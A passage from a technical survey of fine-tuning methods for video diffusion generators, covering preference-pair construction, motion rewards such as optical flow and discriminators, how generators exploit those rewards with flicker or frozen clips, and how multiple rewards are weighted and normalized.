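Liu, Kong and colleagues use a real video as the winner and a noised and then denoised copy of it as the loser. They find the stretch of frames where the copy differs most from the original and train only on that stretch. The loser shares the winner's broad movement, as in StructuralDPO, and the method locates the flaws without labelers. They assume that the largest numerical difference is also the worst flaw, but a harmless change in fast-moving water could be numerically larger than a grotesque change in a hand.

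The authenticity score rose from 0.804 to 0.876 and motion smoothness from 0.974 to 0.989. There is no measure of the amount of motion, so the smoother clips could also contain less of it. Annotators comparing four models chose this one for motion dynamics in 65.5 percent of cases, though judging by the percentages there were only 29 samples.

### Damaged copies as losers

The losing clip can be made without a generator. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a real video as the winner and a damaged copy of it as the loser. Some copies run backwards, and others have blocks of up to a fifth of the frames in random order. A third group has blur, shifted colors or added noise, and a fourth combines damage to the order with damage to the picture. An SFT loss on the real video keeps the generator close to ordinary footage.

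This takes little computation compared with generating new clips, since CogVideoX needs about 550 seconds on a fast graphics card to generate one high-resolution clip. It also avoids the main weakness of frame-level rewards, because a reversed clip differs from the original only in the order of its frames.

Thirty people rated clips from the smaller CogVideoX model on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Version | Visual quality | Motion quality | Fit to the prompt |
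|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 3.12 | 2.32 | 3.92 |
| SFT | 2.98 | 2.92 | 3.97 |
| DPO with damaged copies | 3.51 | 3.93 | 4.02 |

Motion quality rose a lot, but a single question covered whether the clip was almost static, whether the movement made sense and whether it was smooth. Cheng and colleagues do not report dynamic degree. In their example clips, SFT produced nearly static scenes, while DPO kept a moderate range of movement.

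The pairs themselves don't teach the model to avoid stillness. A reversed copy moves exactly as much as the original, and a shuffled copy appears to move more. A dancer's foot that passes through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 travels 4 units, but in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 it travels 10. The winner of a shuffled pair is therefore the clip with less motion, as in the pairs that caused motion suppression in ordinary DPO. Frozen or slowed copies would be a natural addition, because the loser would then be the clip with too little movement.

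The method also assumes that the damage resembles the errors generators make. Cheng and colleagues concede that the resemblance is imperfect. Generators seldom play a whole scene backwards, and for some movements, such as a dancer swaying from side to side, the reversed copy is just as good as the original. The paper's proofs that the approach is sound treat a video as a sequence in which each frame depends on the earlier ones. CogVideoX denoises all frames of a clip together, so the proofs do not cover the generator used in the experiments.

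### Reweighting pairs by their motion

All these methods need real videos, except for hand-labeled pairs that share a starting image. Yang and colleagues instead keep pairs of generated clips with different amounts of motion and correct for the difference in the loss. In their method, motion-corrective DPO, a reward model scores several clips for each prompt. The clip with the highest overall score becomes the winner and the one with the lowest becomes the loser. The reward model also scores object motion and camera motion separately. Let $d$ be the winner's object-motion score minus the loser's, plus the same difference for camera motion. The two clips then get the weights

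$$w_w = 0.5 + \sigma(d), \qquad w_l = 2 - w_w$$

and the loss, with $a$ and $b$ as in Flow-DPO, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,(w_w a - w_l b)\big)\right]$$

If both clips move equally, $d = 0$, both weights are 1, and the loss is the ordinary one. Suppose instead that the winner is the still dancer and the loser is the leaping one, with $d = -2$. Since $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$, the winner's weight is 0.62 and the loser's is 1.38.

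Yang and colleagues explain the first weight by saying that a winner with little motion should have less influence. They do not explain the second, which has the opposite effect because it multiplies $b$, the term for the losing clip. The printed formula therefore pulls the generator less toward the still dancer but pushes it harder away from the leaping one.

A simple calculation suggests that the two changes could cancel out, assuming each clip's influence is proportional to its distance from the generator's average motion. If the average clip has a motion score of 2, the winner 1 and the loser 3, then the winner and loser are equally far from the average and have equal influence.

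| Weights (winner, loser) | Pull toward the winner | Push away from the loser | Net effect on motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Printed formula (0.62, 1.38) | −0.62 | −1.38 | −2 |
| Both reduced (0.62, 0.62) | −0.62 | −0.62 | −1.24 |

Because the weights always add up to 2, the formula only shifts pressure from one clip to the other. Weakening the training signal that favors still clips would require lowering both weights. Real training is more complicated, since clips differ in more than motion and may not be equally far from the average. The code may also differ from the printed formula.

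The measured results look much better than the formula would lead one to expect. These are the dynamic-degree scores for VideoCrafter2:

| Version | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 42.50 |
| VideoDPO | 32.64 |
| Correction for object motion only | 40.57 |
| Correction for camera motion only | 38.65 |
| Correction for both | 43.26 |

The full method avoided the loss that VideoDPO caused, and smoothness and subject consistency ended slightly above their starting values. However, the rise from 32.64 to 43.26 cannot be credited to the weights alone, because VideoDPO's labels came from OmniScore, while Yang and colleagues relabeled the same dataset with their own reward model. Lively videos may have been the winners more often under the new labels.

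The three corrected versions get their labels from the same source, and the full correction did best among them. But its lead over the object-motion version is only 2.7 points, about the size of the sampling error. A run on the new labels with both weights fixed at 1 would show how much the labels help without reweighting, and a run with both weights lowered for calm winners would test the correction that seems to be intended. Unlike matched pairs, this approach relies on the reward model to measure motion accurately.

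## Rewards that pay for motion, and how they are gamed

Several teams have tried to prevent motion suppression by rewarding movement. Whether this works depends on what the reward measures. A generator can raise a simple motion score by shaking the picture, and some rules meant to make movement realistic are easiest to satisfy with a still video.

### What optical flow also rewards

The simplest motion reward is the average size of the optical flow. For a clip with $T$ frames of $P$ pixels, let $u_t(p)$ be the estimated movement of pixel $p$ between frame $t$ and the next one. The reward is

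$$R_{\text{flow}} = \frac{1}{(T-1)P}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{p}\lVert u_t(p)\rVert$$

*Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback* (2024) compared optical flow and image scorers, such as HPSv2 and PickScore, as rewards for tuning a text-to-video generator.

This reward counts all movement equally, wherever it comes from. If the dancer fills 5 percent of the picture and moves 10 pixels per frame against a still background, the average flow is 0.5 pixels per frame. If she stands still while the camera pans by 1 pixel per frame, the average is 1.0. Randomly shifting each frame of a still picture by up to 6 pixels in each direction gives an average of about 6.3, over twelve times the score for the dancer's movement.

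Flicker and warping textures can raise the score too. A flow network estimates movement by matching patterns in one frame with patterns in the next. If the pattern on a costume keeps changing, the network may match it to the wrong place and estimate movement where there is none.

*NoisEasier* (2026), which optimizes a clip's starting noise instead of the generator's weights, uses a flow reward that suppresses global camera motion and penalizes abrupt changes in the size of the flow. Pans and random shaking move the whole picture together, so they should receive little reward. A texture that crawls steadily across the costume could still pass both checks.

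The training runs below include probable cases of flicker and texture artifacts. Camera shake appears in them only as something that researchers guard against.

### A threshold on the flow

When the reward is plain average flow, a generator can always increase its reward by making motion faster. A threshold removes that incentive. If the reward were 1 for clips that VBench counts as dynamic and 0 for the rest, extra speed would not raise the reward of a clip that already passed. But a hard threshold gives the generator no signal for improving clips far below it, since a group of nearly still clips would all get 0.

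*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* uses a ramp that levels off, which it calls the dynamic-tracking reward. The training code takes eight pairs of neighboring frames, spread over a 53-frame clip, and computes RAFT flow for each pair. It averages the fastest 5 percent of pixels in pair $k$ to get $m_k$, then calculates

$$R_{\text{dt}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\min\!\left(\frac{m_k}{\tau},\,1\right), \qquad \tau = \frac{6\,\min(H,W)}{256}$$

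Here $H$ and $W$ are the height and width in pixels. The threshold grows with the resolution because the same movement covers more pixels in a larger picture. For the 480-by-832 clips of Wan 2.1, $\tau$ is 11.25 pixels per frame. At 15 frames per second, an object moving at that speed would cross about a third of the picture's height each second.

The cap applies to each pair before averaging, so one large jump contributes at most an eighth of the full reward. To score well, a generator has to spread movement over the clip.

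The researchers added this reward, with a weight of 0.7, to a mixture of the image scorer HPSv3 and VideoReward's text-alignment and motion-quality heads. They compared three mixtures on the small Wan 2.1 model.

| Rewards | Dynamic degree | VBench total |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| VideoReward alone | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| HPSv3 instead of the visual-quality head | 5.56 | 80.39 |
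| The same, plus dynamic tracking | 75.00 | 84.13 |

Without the motion term, swapping in HPSv3 raised the total above its starting value even though the clips lost almost all their movement. Adding the term reversed this loss of movement.

The rise in dynamic degree mainly shows that the generator learned what the reward measured, because the reward and the metric both use the fastest 5 percent of RAFT flow. Motion smoothness and subject consistency are more informative. Smoothness barely changed, from 98.48 before tuning to 98.44 after, which is evidence against severe shaking. Subject consistency rose from 91.78 to 98.31.

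The flickering score, however, fell from 98.95 to 97.25, which means the average pixel change between frames rose from about 2.7 to 7.0 on the 255-point scale. Since the score comes from static-scene prompts, the generator either flickered more or added movement that nobody had requested. The detailed results don't include a run without the motion reward, so the reward may not be the cause. But it ignores the prompt, so it would score a video of a statue in an empty square higher if the statue swayed.

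### Why image-to-video got a second version

For the image-to-video generator SkyReels, the researchers replaced the ramp with a window. They subtract the median flow $\tilde m_k$ of each frame pair from $m_k$ and average the result over the eight pairs to get $m_{\text{fg}}$. The reward is then

$$R_{\text{dt2}} = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{fg}}-3}{2},0,1\right)\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{8-m_{\text{fg}}}{3},0,1\right)$$

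where $\mathrm{clip}$ limits each factor to between 0 and 1. The reward is zero up to 3 pixels per frame, rises to 1 at 5, and falls back to zero at 8.

The paper's stated reason for the change is that more flow should not keep increasing the reward, but this can't fully explain it because the first version already stops rising at $\tau$. The window also gives very fast movement a lower reward than moderate movement, and subtracting the median removes most of the reward for moving the camera. The subtraction could matter more in image-to-video generation, where sliding the camera over the input image may be an easy way to create flow without animating the subject. The paper does not report a generator that exploited the first version, so the second seems to address a problem the researchers expected rather than one they observed.

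The following invented clips, all 400 pixels high, show how the three rewards differ. The dancer again fills 5 percent of the picture.

| Clip | Average flow | Dynamic tracking | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dancer moves 5 pixels per frame | 0.25 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| The dancer moves 10 pixels per frame | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| She is frozen; the camera pans 10 pixels per frame | 10.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
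| She is frozen; the picture shakes by up to 6 pixels | 6.3 | 0.64 | 0 |

The second version gives no reward for the pan or the shaking, because every pixel moves by the same amount. A zoom can still earn a reward, because it moves the edges of the picture faster than the middle. A texture that warps in one small area can earn one too. The window also gives no reward for the fast dancer, even if the prompt asks for a leap.

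On SkyReels, dynamic degree rose from 64.63 to 72.36, and the flickering score hardly changed. But two other reinforcement-learning methods trained on the same reward mixture ended at 47.56 and 51.22, well below the starting point. So an explicit motion reward didn't guarantee more motion, and the training method made a large difference.

The result also changed with resolution. When the researchers tuned SkyReels at its native height of 544 pixels, dynamic degree fell from 54.10 to 49.19, though it stayed above the untuned model's 38.62 with classifier-free guidance. They had also halved the weight of VideoReward's motion-quality head and changed how they scaled the rewards. The window may have contributed, because if its limits stayed at 3, 5 and 8 pixels, movement that received the full reward at the smaller size would cover 6.8 pixels per frame at the larger size and receive a reward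 of 0.4.

### Rules that a still clip satisfies

Some rewards concern the form of the movement instead of its amount. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, tuned a generator to make objects fall, fly and slide according to Newton's laws. Under constant forces, an object's velocity changes by the same amount in every frame. With optical flow $\phi_t$ as the estimate of velocity, this gives a penalty that should be close to zero:

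$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{kinematic}} = \lVert \phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

A ball that falls by 1, 2, 3 and 4 pixels in successive frames satisfies the rule exactly, but so does one that hangs in the air or floats down at a constant 2 pixels per frame. If the ball disappears, the penalty is also zero because nothing is left to move.

Le and colleagues report this last case as reward hacking, in which objects vanish to minimize motion. They counter it with a second penalty for differences between the features of each generated frame and those of the matching frame from a physics simulation. The features come from V-JEPA 2, a newer version of the video model that Prabhudesai and colleagues used as a reward. An empty frame no longer scores well, because the simulated frame contains a ball. This requires a reference video for each training example, which simulation can supply for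 falling objects but not for a dancer.

### Comparing movement with real video

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, met the same difficulty with another physical rule. They started from the idea that a moving surface keeps its brightness. If $I$ is the brightness at a pixel and $\mathbf{u}$ its velocity, then

$$\delta = \frac{\partial I}{\partial t} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla I$$

should be near zero. When a bright patch of costume moves to the right, the pixels in its path change brightness by exactly the amount that the movement predicts. Flicker changes brightness without such movement, so it makes $\delta$ larger.

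Minimizing $\delta$ directly produced blurry, static clips. Both faults lower $\delta$, since a frozen frame has no brightness changes to explain and blur reduces the brightness differences between neighboring pixels. Real videos have a nonzero $\delta$ because lighting changes and cameras add noise.

Ye and colleagues therefore use $\delta$ as evidence and let a discriminator judge it. A discriminator is a network trained to distinguish real videos from generated ones, and its output serves as the reward. They use two:

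- The instantaneous motion reward comes from a network that receives maps of $\delta$ between neighboring frames, along with the flow network's confidence in its estimates.
- The long-term motion reward comes from a network that receives the paths of 1,024 points, chosen at random in the first frame and tracked through the clip. It can detect faults that develop slowly, such as an arm that drifts away from its shoulder.

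The generator makes a batch of clips, and each clip's advantage (its reward minus the batch average) weights the denoising loss on it. The loss also has a supervised fine-tuning term on real videos. The discriminators then train on the newest generated clips, so they keep up with the generator's changing faults. *MoGAN* (2025) also trains a discriminator on optical flow, but it uses an adversarial loss on the generator, whereas SHIFT passes only the reward from the discriminators to the generator.

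SHIFT addresses the loss of motion in image-to-video models during fine-tuning, which happens even without preference labels. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion on about 4,000 clips from DAVIS, a standard video collection, its dynamic degree fell from 67 to 33 percent. In the table, the motion group averages VBench's flickering, smoothness and dynamic-degree scores. FVD, the Fréchet video distance, measures how far the statistics of generated clips are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

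| Version | Motion score | VBench motion group | VBench appearance group | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 4.39 | 85.89 | 83.68 | 395.87 |
| SFT | 2.69 | 76.09 | 85.07 | 322.81 |
| SHIFT | 4.40 | 86.70 | 83.69 | 396.45 |

SHIFT avoided the loss of motion, but it left the generator close to its starting point on almost every measure and did not match SFT's improvement in FVD. Results were similar on the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2, whose motion score was 2.96 before tuning, 1.94 after SFT and 2.93 after SHIFT. These runs are good evidence that SHIFT preserves motion, but only weak evidence that it adds any.

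### How generators gamed SHIFT's rewards

Simplified versions of SHIFT produced some of the clearest examples of a generator exploiting a motion reward. A version trained with only the instantaneous reward, without the full method's stabilizing measures, raised the VBench motion group score to 91.01, the highest in the main component comparison. But the appearance group score fell to 81.62, and FVD worsened to 502.60. The separate motion score was 4.29, slightly below the untuned model's.

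A smaller discriminator network, ResNet-34, made the problem worse. The motion score reached 5.66 and the VBench motion group 94.72, while the appearance group fell to 77.27 and FVD rose to 636.2. Ye and colleagues conclude that the generator was creating superficial texture artifacts instead of real movement. ResNet-34 works mainly with local patterns, which may be easier to imitate than movement across the whole picture. The scores fit this explanation, but other damage to the image could also produce them.

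Adding the long-term reward, which tracks points over the whole clip, to an otherwise identical run raised dynamic degree from 68.54 to 75.93 and left appearance about the same. Shimmering fabric can look like movement between two frames, but it doesn't move a tracked point on the dancer's hand across the stage.

A reward that worked early in training could also fail later. With both rewards and fixed discriminators, the overall VBench score fell from 84.76 at the seventh epoch to 81.90 at the ninth. The reward rose throughout, from −5.15 to −2.22. When the discriminators kept training, the overall score stayed between 84.6 and 84.8.

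A discriminator learns what good motion looks like from the real videos in its training data. If those videos were all slow, a lively clip would be easy to identify as generated, and the reward would favor stillness. Neither of SHIFT's motion inputs includes the prompt, so if the prompt asks for a dancer to leap, a video of the dancer walking convincingly could score as well as one of the dancer leaping.

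### Weighting distillation by a motion score

Distillation trains a fast generator, the student, to imitate a slower one, the teacher. *Reward Forcing* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used distillation to turn the small Wan 2.1 into a model that generates long videos piece by piece in real time. (Zhang and colleagues' similarly named method, described earlier, used an image reward.) Such students tend to copy the opening frame, and their videos become still. Ordinary distillation does little to correct this, because still clips look good and are already close to what the teacher might produce.

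Lu and colleagues therefore give clips with better motion more influence. They multiply the distillation gradient for each clip by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r$ is the score from VideoReward's motion-quality head. The constant $\beta$ controls how much the score matters. If two clips differ by one point, the better one counts 2.7 times as much at $\beta=1$, 7.4 times at $\beta=1/2$ and 148 times at $\beta=1/5$.

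| $\beta$ | Dynamic degree | Motion smoothness | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 43.75 | 98.91 | 71.42 |
| 1 | 54.68 | 98.31 | 71.73 |
| 1/2 | 64.06 | 98.82 | 70.57 |
| 1/3 | 58.59 | 98.43 | 69.29 |
| 1/5 | 94.53 | 96.40 | 68.26 |

The figures for dynamic degree are consistent with a test set of 128 clips, which is small enough that the differences among the three middle settings could be chance. The jump at $\beta=1/5$ is far too large to be chance. Almost every clip counted as dynamic at that setting, but smoothness and imaging quality fell, and background consistency dropped to 92.40 from 95.07 at $\beta=1/2$. Real movement would also lower consistency, but it would not necessarily make the motion less smooth or the frames worse, so some of the added flow probably came from faults. Lu and colleagues chose $\beta=1/2$ as a compromise. *Helios*, which used the same kind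 of weighting, ended up with severe flicker.

Surprisingly, this head increased motion even though it scored smoothly slowed clips higher. One possible explanation is that the student's videos can suddenly jump back to the look of the first frame, and the head tended to penalize interruptions. The update also still pulls every clip toward the teacher, whose videos contain more movement. The weighting changes the strength of this pull for each clip but never pushes the student away from the teacher.

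Lu and colleagues also increased motion by replacing the student's fixed memory of the first frames with a running average that includes later ones. This change raised dynamic degree from 35.15 to 43.75 before they added the reward. On 60-second videos, the complete system had a dynamic degree of 66.95, compared with 35.54 for LongLive, the existing method with the best overall score.

### A reward model that receives frame differences

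Li, Gao and colleagues gave their reward model for video editing motion as a separate input, because their tests had shown that the base model's features contained little sign of mild stutter. The base model was trained on about 7,700 pairs of source and edited videos, each rated by around six people. The researchers changed it in four steps.

1. **Frame differences.** For each pair of neighboring frames in the edited video, they compute $\Delta_t = \tanh(x_{t+1}-x_t)$ and feed the result into the network together with the ordinary frames. The tanh function limits the effect of very large changes. A frozen clip gives only zeros, and a hold-2 copy gives zeros in every second difference, so even mild stutter leaves an obvious pattern.
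2. **Clips with too little motion.** They train the model to score each original edit above its hold-2, hold-4 and frozen copies.
3. **Clips with false motion.** They also make copies in which each frame has its own random shift of up to 6 pixels and rotation of up to 2 degrees. The model has to score the original above these too, so it can't succeed by rewarding any change between frames.
4. **An anchor to the original scores.** On ordinary edits, an extra loss keeps the new scores correlated with those of a frozen copy of the base model. This preserves what the model had learned about quality in general.

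They then removed one component at a time.

| Version | Prefers the original to hold-2 | Prefers the original to jitter | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without the anchor | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Without jittered clips | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |

Training only on altered clips taught the model to detect motion but made it worse at judging quality. Adding the anchor restored the correlation with human ratings, and detection of mild stutter also improved. In the third row, the model trained without jittered examples detected every hold-2 copy but did no better than chance at distinguishing real movement from shaking.

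The full model never ranked a held or frozen copy above the original on the motion ladder. It also scored the original above the smoothly slowed copy in 95 percent of comparisons, although its training data included no smooth slowdowns.

The model had more trouble judging movement that was coherent but wrong. In the human study, it matched the majority judgment on 77 percent of the clips whose motion came from an unrelated video, compared with 90 percent of hold-2 clips and 93 percent of hold-4 clips. The model learns from random jitter to reject incoherent movement, but a person walking with someone else's gait still moves coherently.

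### Why one flow reward reduced motion

Li, Gao and colleagues used their model as a reward in the two backpropagation setups described earlier. Motion rose by 1 percent on the UniVideo edits that had motion to begin with, and by 9 percent on CogVideoX-2b. The optical-flow reward, which the paper calls "RAFT flow", cut motion by 35 percent on those UniVideo edits and by 88 percent on CogVideoX-2b.

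The paper does not define the optical-flow reward and attributes these losses only to the combination of reward and generator, so they may not show that adding optical flow to a reward can backfire. The reward may have been based on warping error, which the paper computes with RAFT and which almost disappears when a clip freezes. If so, the reward favored predictable flow, and the losses would be unsurprising.

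A separate experiment added a flow term to the base reward. The term measures how closely the movement in the edit matches that in the source video. With this term, motion rose by 12 percent in fine-tuning on UniVideo and by 52 percent when the researchers optimized the starting noise of individual clips. The composite reward had reduced motion in both tests.

The added term was less reliable than the built-in motion input. With the added term, an altered copy ranked first on the ladder 31 percent of the time, down from 51 percent, while the motion-aware model reduced this to zero. The added term also correlated slightly less with human ratings than the base model did (0.46 against 0.49).

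### More motion or the right motion

In the editing studies described earlier, people's ratings of edits rose with how faithfully the movement matched the source but were unrelated to the amount of movement. This is a good reason to distinguish rewards for more motion from rewards for motion that fits. A reward for faithful movement also limits how much motion can raise the score, because once a person in the edit walks as the person in the source does, walking faster lowers it.

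Text-to-video generation usually has no source to match. *GraftOOD* (2026) increased dynamic degree by adding outside example videos to reward training, but cautions that a higher dynamic degree does not by itself show that motion is coherent. A higher dynamic degree also doesn't show that the motion fits the prompt. None of the text-to-video motion rewards described so far takes the prompt into account.

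*EmoReward* (2026), which tunes generators to express emotions, sets a target for the amount of movement. It converts the average flow $\bar m$ into an activity level $E = 1-\exp(-\bar m/\sigma_E)$, which runs from 0 for a still clip toward 1 for a very lively one. The reward includes the term

$$1 - |E - a^*|$$

where $a^*$ is the activity that suits the intensity of the requested emotion. With a target of 0.2 for a calm scene, a still clip gets 0.8 and a lively one with $E=0.9$ gets 0.3. With a target of 0.8 for an excited scene, they get 0.2 and 0.9.

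The rest of *EmoReward*'s motion score favors smooth flow, a steady camera, low warping error and little flicker. A frozen clip does well on all four, so the activity term has to outweigh them when the scene should contain movement. The activity target also covers only the amount of motion, so a dancer who spins could match it as well as one who leaps.

*MotionInsight* (2026) scores the motion of each object separately. To build preference pairs for DPO, it generates eight clips for each prompt and uses a vision-language model to find the important moving objects in each clip. It multiplies three scores for each object, then gives the clip the score of its worst object, so good motion in one object can't make up for bad motion in another.

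Taking the minimum could still discourage movement. Suppose each moving object has a 20 percent chance of a visible fault. A clip with one moving object would then be free of faults 80 percent of the time, but a clip with three only 51 percent of the time. Selecting the best of eight clips would favor clips with fewer moving objects, unless another part of the reward checks that everything that should be moving is moving.

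## Combining several rewards

Developers often train on several rewards at once, so that a trick that raises one score lowers another. If the prompt asks for a dancer leaping, a beautiful still picture would score well on an image reward but poorly on a motion reward. Shaking the picture would raise the motion score, but the blurred frames would lower the image score. Ideally, only a video of a clean leap scores well on both.

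This works only if the rewards do not share an exploit. If a change to the clip alters reward $k$ by $\delta_k$, and that reward has weight $w_k$, the total changes by

$$\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k$$

The trick pays as long as this sum is positive, however many rewards are in the mix.

### LongCat-Video's four rewards

The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* describes a mix of four scores, each with a weight of 1. Two are the HPSv3 scores described earlier, so an image scorer accounts for half of the total weight. The other two, for motion quality and text alignment, come from versions of VideoReward that the team fine-tuned on its own labels.

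The motion scorer receives only grayscale video, both in training and when it scores clips, because it had given certain colors higher scores. The generator could have exploited this by changing the palette to raise its motion score. With grayscale input, the error on held-out clips also began to rise later in training than it had with color, a sign of less overfitting. The text-alignment scorer still receives color because checking a clip against its prompt requires it. Grayscale removes the color exploit but does not itself address motion suppression.

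Whether the combined reward discourages stillness depends largely on the motion score of a calm clip. The table gives hypothetical changes in each score, in standard deviations, when the dancer slows down.

| Reward | Motion scorer penalizes the slower clip | Motion scorer favors it |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3-general | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| HPSv3-percentile | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Text alignment | −0.4 | −0.4 |
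| Motion quality | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| Total | −0.2 | +0.9 |

The case in the last column is a real possibility because the original VideoReward's motion-quality head usually gave higher scores to smoothly slowed edits. LongCat-Video's version was trained on additional labels, which may have changed this.

### Does the mix prevent hacking?

The LongCat team argues that combining rewards makes hacking less likely because the rewards constrain one another. Its evidence is reward curves that rise together and sample frames in which training on HPSv3 alone produces a static clip. The rising curves are weak evidence, because hacking also raises scores. The frames are more direct, but they do not show how often the problem occurs. The team's ablations cover the weighting of the loss and the divisor used for advantages, but none removes one reward and measures motion.

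Human ratings compare the finished generator with other companies' generators, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward mix either. In image-to-video generation, raters gave LongCat-Video 3.59 out of 5 for motion quality, lower than its three competitors, under guidelines that penalized both prolonged stillness and excessive jitter. The reinforcement learning used only text-to-video prompts, so this result is weak evidence about the reward mix.

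The closest comparison from another group is *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, which combined nearly the same rewards as LongCat-Video, using HPSv3 with VideoReward's text-alignment and motion-quality heads. These rewards did not counterbalance one another, and the clips were almost still until the dynamic-tracking reward was added. However, the training method was different from LongCat-Video's, and the motion head had no extra fine-tuning or grayscale input.

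*WorldAlign* reports a similar pattern. Its geometry reward checks whether the static parts of a scene stay consistent, and excludes moving subjects to avoid penalizing them. Used alone, this reward reduced geometric errors but also suppressed motion, since a scene is easy to keep consistent if the camera barely moves. Adding a camera reward raised dynamic degree from 0.42 to 0.70. In both studies, the added reward directly discouraged the exploit that the other rewards shared.

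Multiplying scores can block an exploit that adding them leaves open. Suppose a still clip scores 0.95 for smoothness and 0.05 for amount of motion, while a clip of a leap with a slight stutter scores 0.50 and 0.45. The still clip wins on the sum, 1.00 to 0.95, but loses on the product, 0.05 to 0.23. *Stream4D* (2026), which tunes generators that produce video piece by piece, uses a multiplicative gate of this kind in its motion term. Without the gate, clips froze on two of three generators, because nearly static video easily met the requirements for smooth and rigid movement. In another test, dropping the reward for a consistent 3D reconstruction sometimes produced the most motion of all, but the scenes lost their coherence.

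### Adding first or normalizing first

Equal weights do not give rewards equal influence. Suppose four dancer clips have quality scores of 10, 9, 8 and 7 and motion scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. These can be combined by adding the raw scores and computing the GRPO advantage from the totals, or by computing a separate advantage for each reward and adding those.

| Quality | Motion | Raw scores added first | Each reward normalized first |
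|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | +1.34 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.2 | +0.45 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.3 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.4 | −1.34 | 0 |

With the first method, the stillest clip gets an advantage of +1.34, exactly what it would get from the quality score alone. The motion reward in the formula has no effect because its scores vary only a tenth as much as the quality scores. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training language models to turn music into programs, warns more generally that the reward components with the most variance can dominate the total.

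With the second method, the quality advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the motion advantages are the same numbers with opposite signs, so every total is zero. The group therefore doesn't push the generator toward stillness or movement. A weight of 10 on the raw motion score would have the same effect here, but it might not on another prompt if the scores vary by different amounts.

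*GDPO* (2026) proposes the second method for language models, followed by another normalization across the whole batch. It also points out that ordinary GRPO loses information when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Two answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as two answers with totals of 0 and 2, even if the answer with a total of 2 met two goals instead of one.

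But normalizing first can amplify noise in the scores. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that normalizing effectively divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation on the prompt. If the four motion scores had been 0.101, 0.102, 0.103 and 0.104, they would still have canceled the quality scores completely, even though the differences might be only scorer error.

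LongCat-Video also normalizes each reward separately, but it uses the larger divisor described earlier, the reward's largest deviation in any group of the batch. Each batch contains 64 prompts with four clips each. In the example, the two rewards then cancel only if the group's deviation is the same fraction of the batch maximum for both. If no other group's quality scores vary more than this one's, but another group's motion scores vary four times as much, the motion advantages shrink to a quarter and the stillest clip gets $1.34 - 0.34 = +1.01$ (calculated from unrounded values). If instead the quality scores vary four times as much in another group and the motion scores vary no more than here, the stillest clip gets −1.01.

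The larger divisor also has a drawback, because a few prompts whose motion varies widely between clips, such as leaps that succeed in some and fail in others, can weaken the motion reward for every other prompt in the batch.

### Rewards that count twice

Normalization gives the rewards equal spread, but it does not remove overlap between them. Olaleye and colleagues give a formula for the influence of each reward $k$ on the total. With normalized advantages $A_k$ and correlations $\rho_{jk}$,

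$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_j w_j A_j,\; A_k\Big) = w_k + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j\,\rho_{jk}$$

As an invented example, suppose the two HPSv3 scores in a mix like LongCat-Video's correlate at 0.8 with each other and at −0.5 with motion quality, and text alignment is uncorrelated with the rest. Each HPSv3 score then has a covariance of $1 + 0.8 - 0.5 = 1.3$ with the total. Motion quality has $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, because the two HPSv3 scores cancel the motion reward's own contribution. With only one HPSv3 score in the mix, motion quality's covariance would be 0.5, and training would favor clips with better motion scores.

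Olaleye and colleagues tested a correction that removes the correlations before adding the advantages. It raised the training reward of a language model learning to use tools when there were three or four rewards, but accuracy on new problems did not improve. The correction can even turn a reward against itself. With two rewards of weights $a > b$, the model learns to lower the second one if their correlation exceeds

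$$\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with those weights and two nearly identical rewards, the score for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13. A lightly weighted motion reward could fall in the same way if it correlated strongly with the main reward.

### Changing the weights during training

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, argue that fixed weights cause two problems. First, the generator can raise one reward at another's expense. If motion rewards are too strong or come too early, it may learn flicker or camera shake, while a strong text-alignment reward can reduce motion. Second, the rewards saturate as training proceeds. The clips for a prompt get more and more similar scores, until their ranking depends mostly on noise.

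Their method, TaRoS, recalculates the weights for every group of clips. It measures how unevenly component $j$'s scores $\mathbf r_j$ are spread over the $G$ clips with the Hoyer index,

$$S(\mathbf r_j) = \frac{\sqrt G - \lVert\mathbf r_j\rVert_1/\lVert\mathbf r_j\rVert_2}{\sqrt G - 1}$$

where $\lVert\mathbf r_j\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute scores and $\lVert\mathbf r_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 0 if all clips have the same score and 1 if only one clip has a score above zero. The component's utility is

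$$g_j = h(\bar r_j - \tau_j) + \beta\,\big[S(\mathbf r_j) - S(\mathbf r_{j+1})\big]$$

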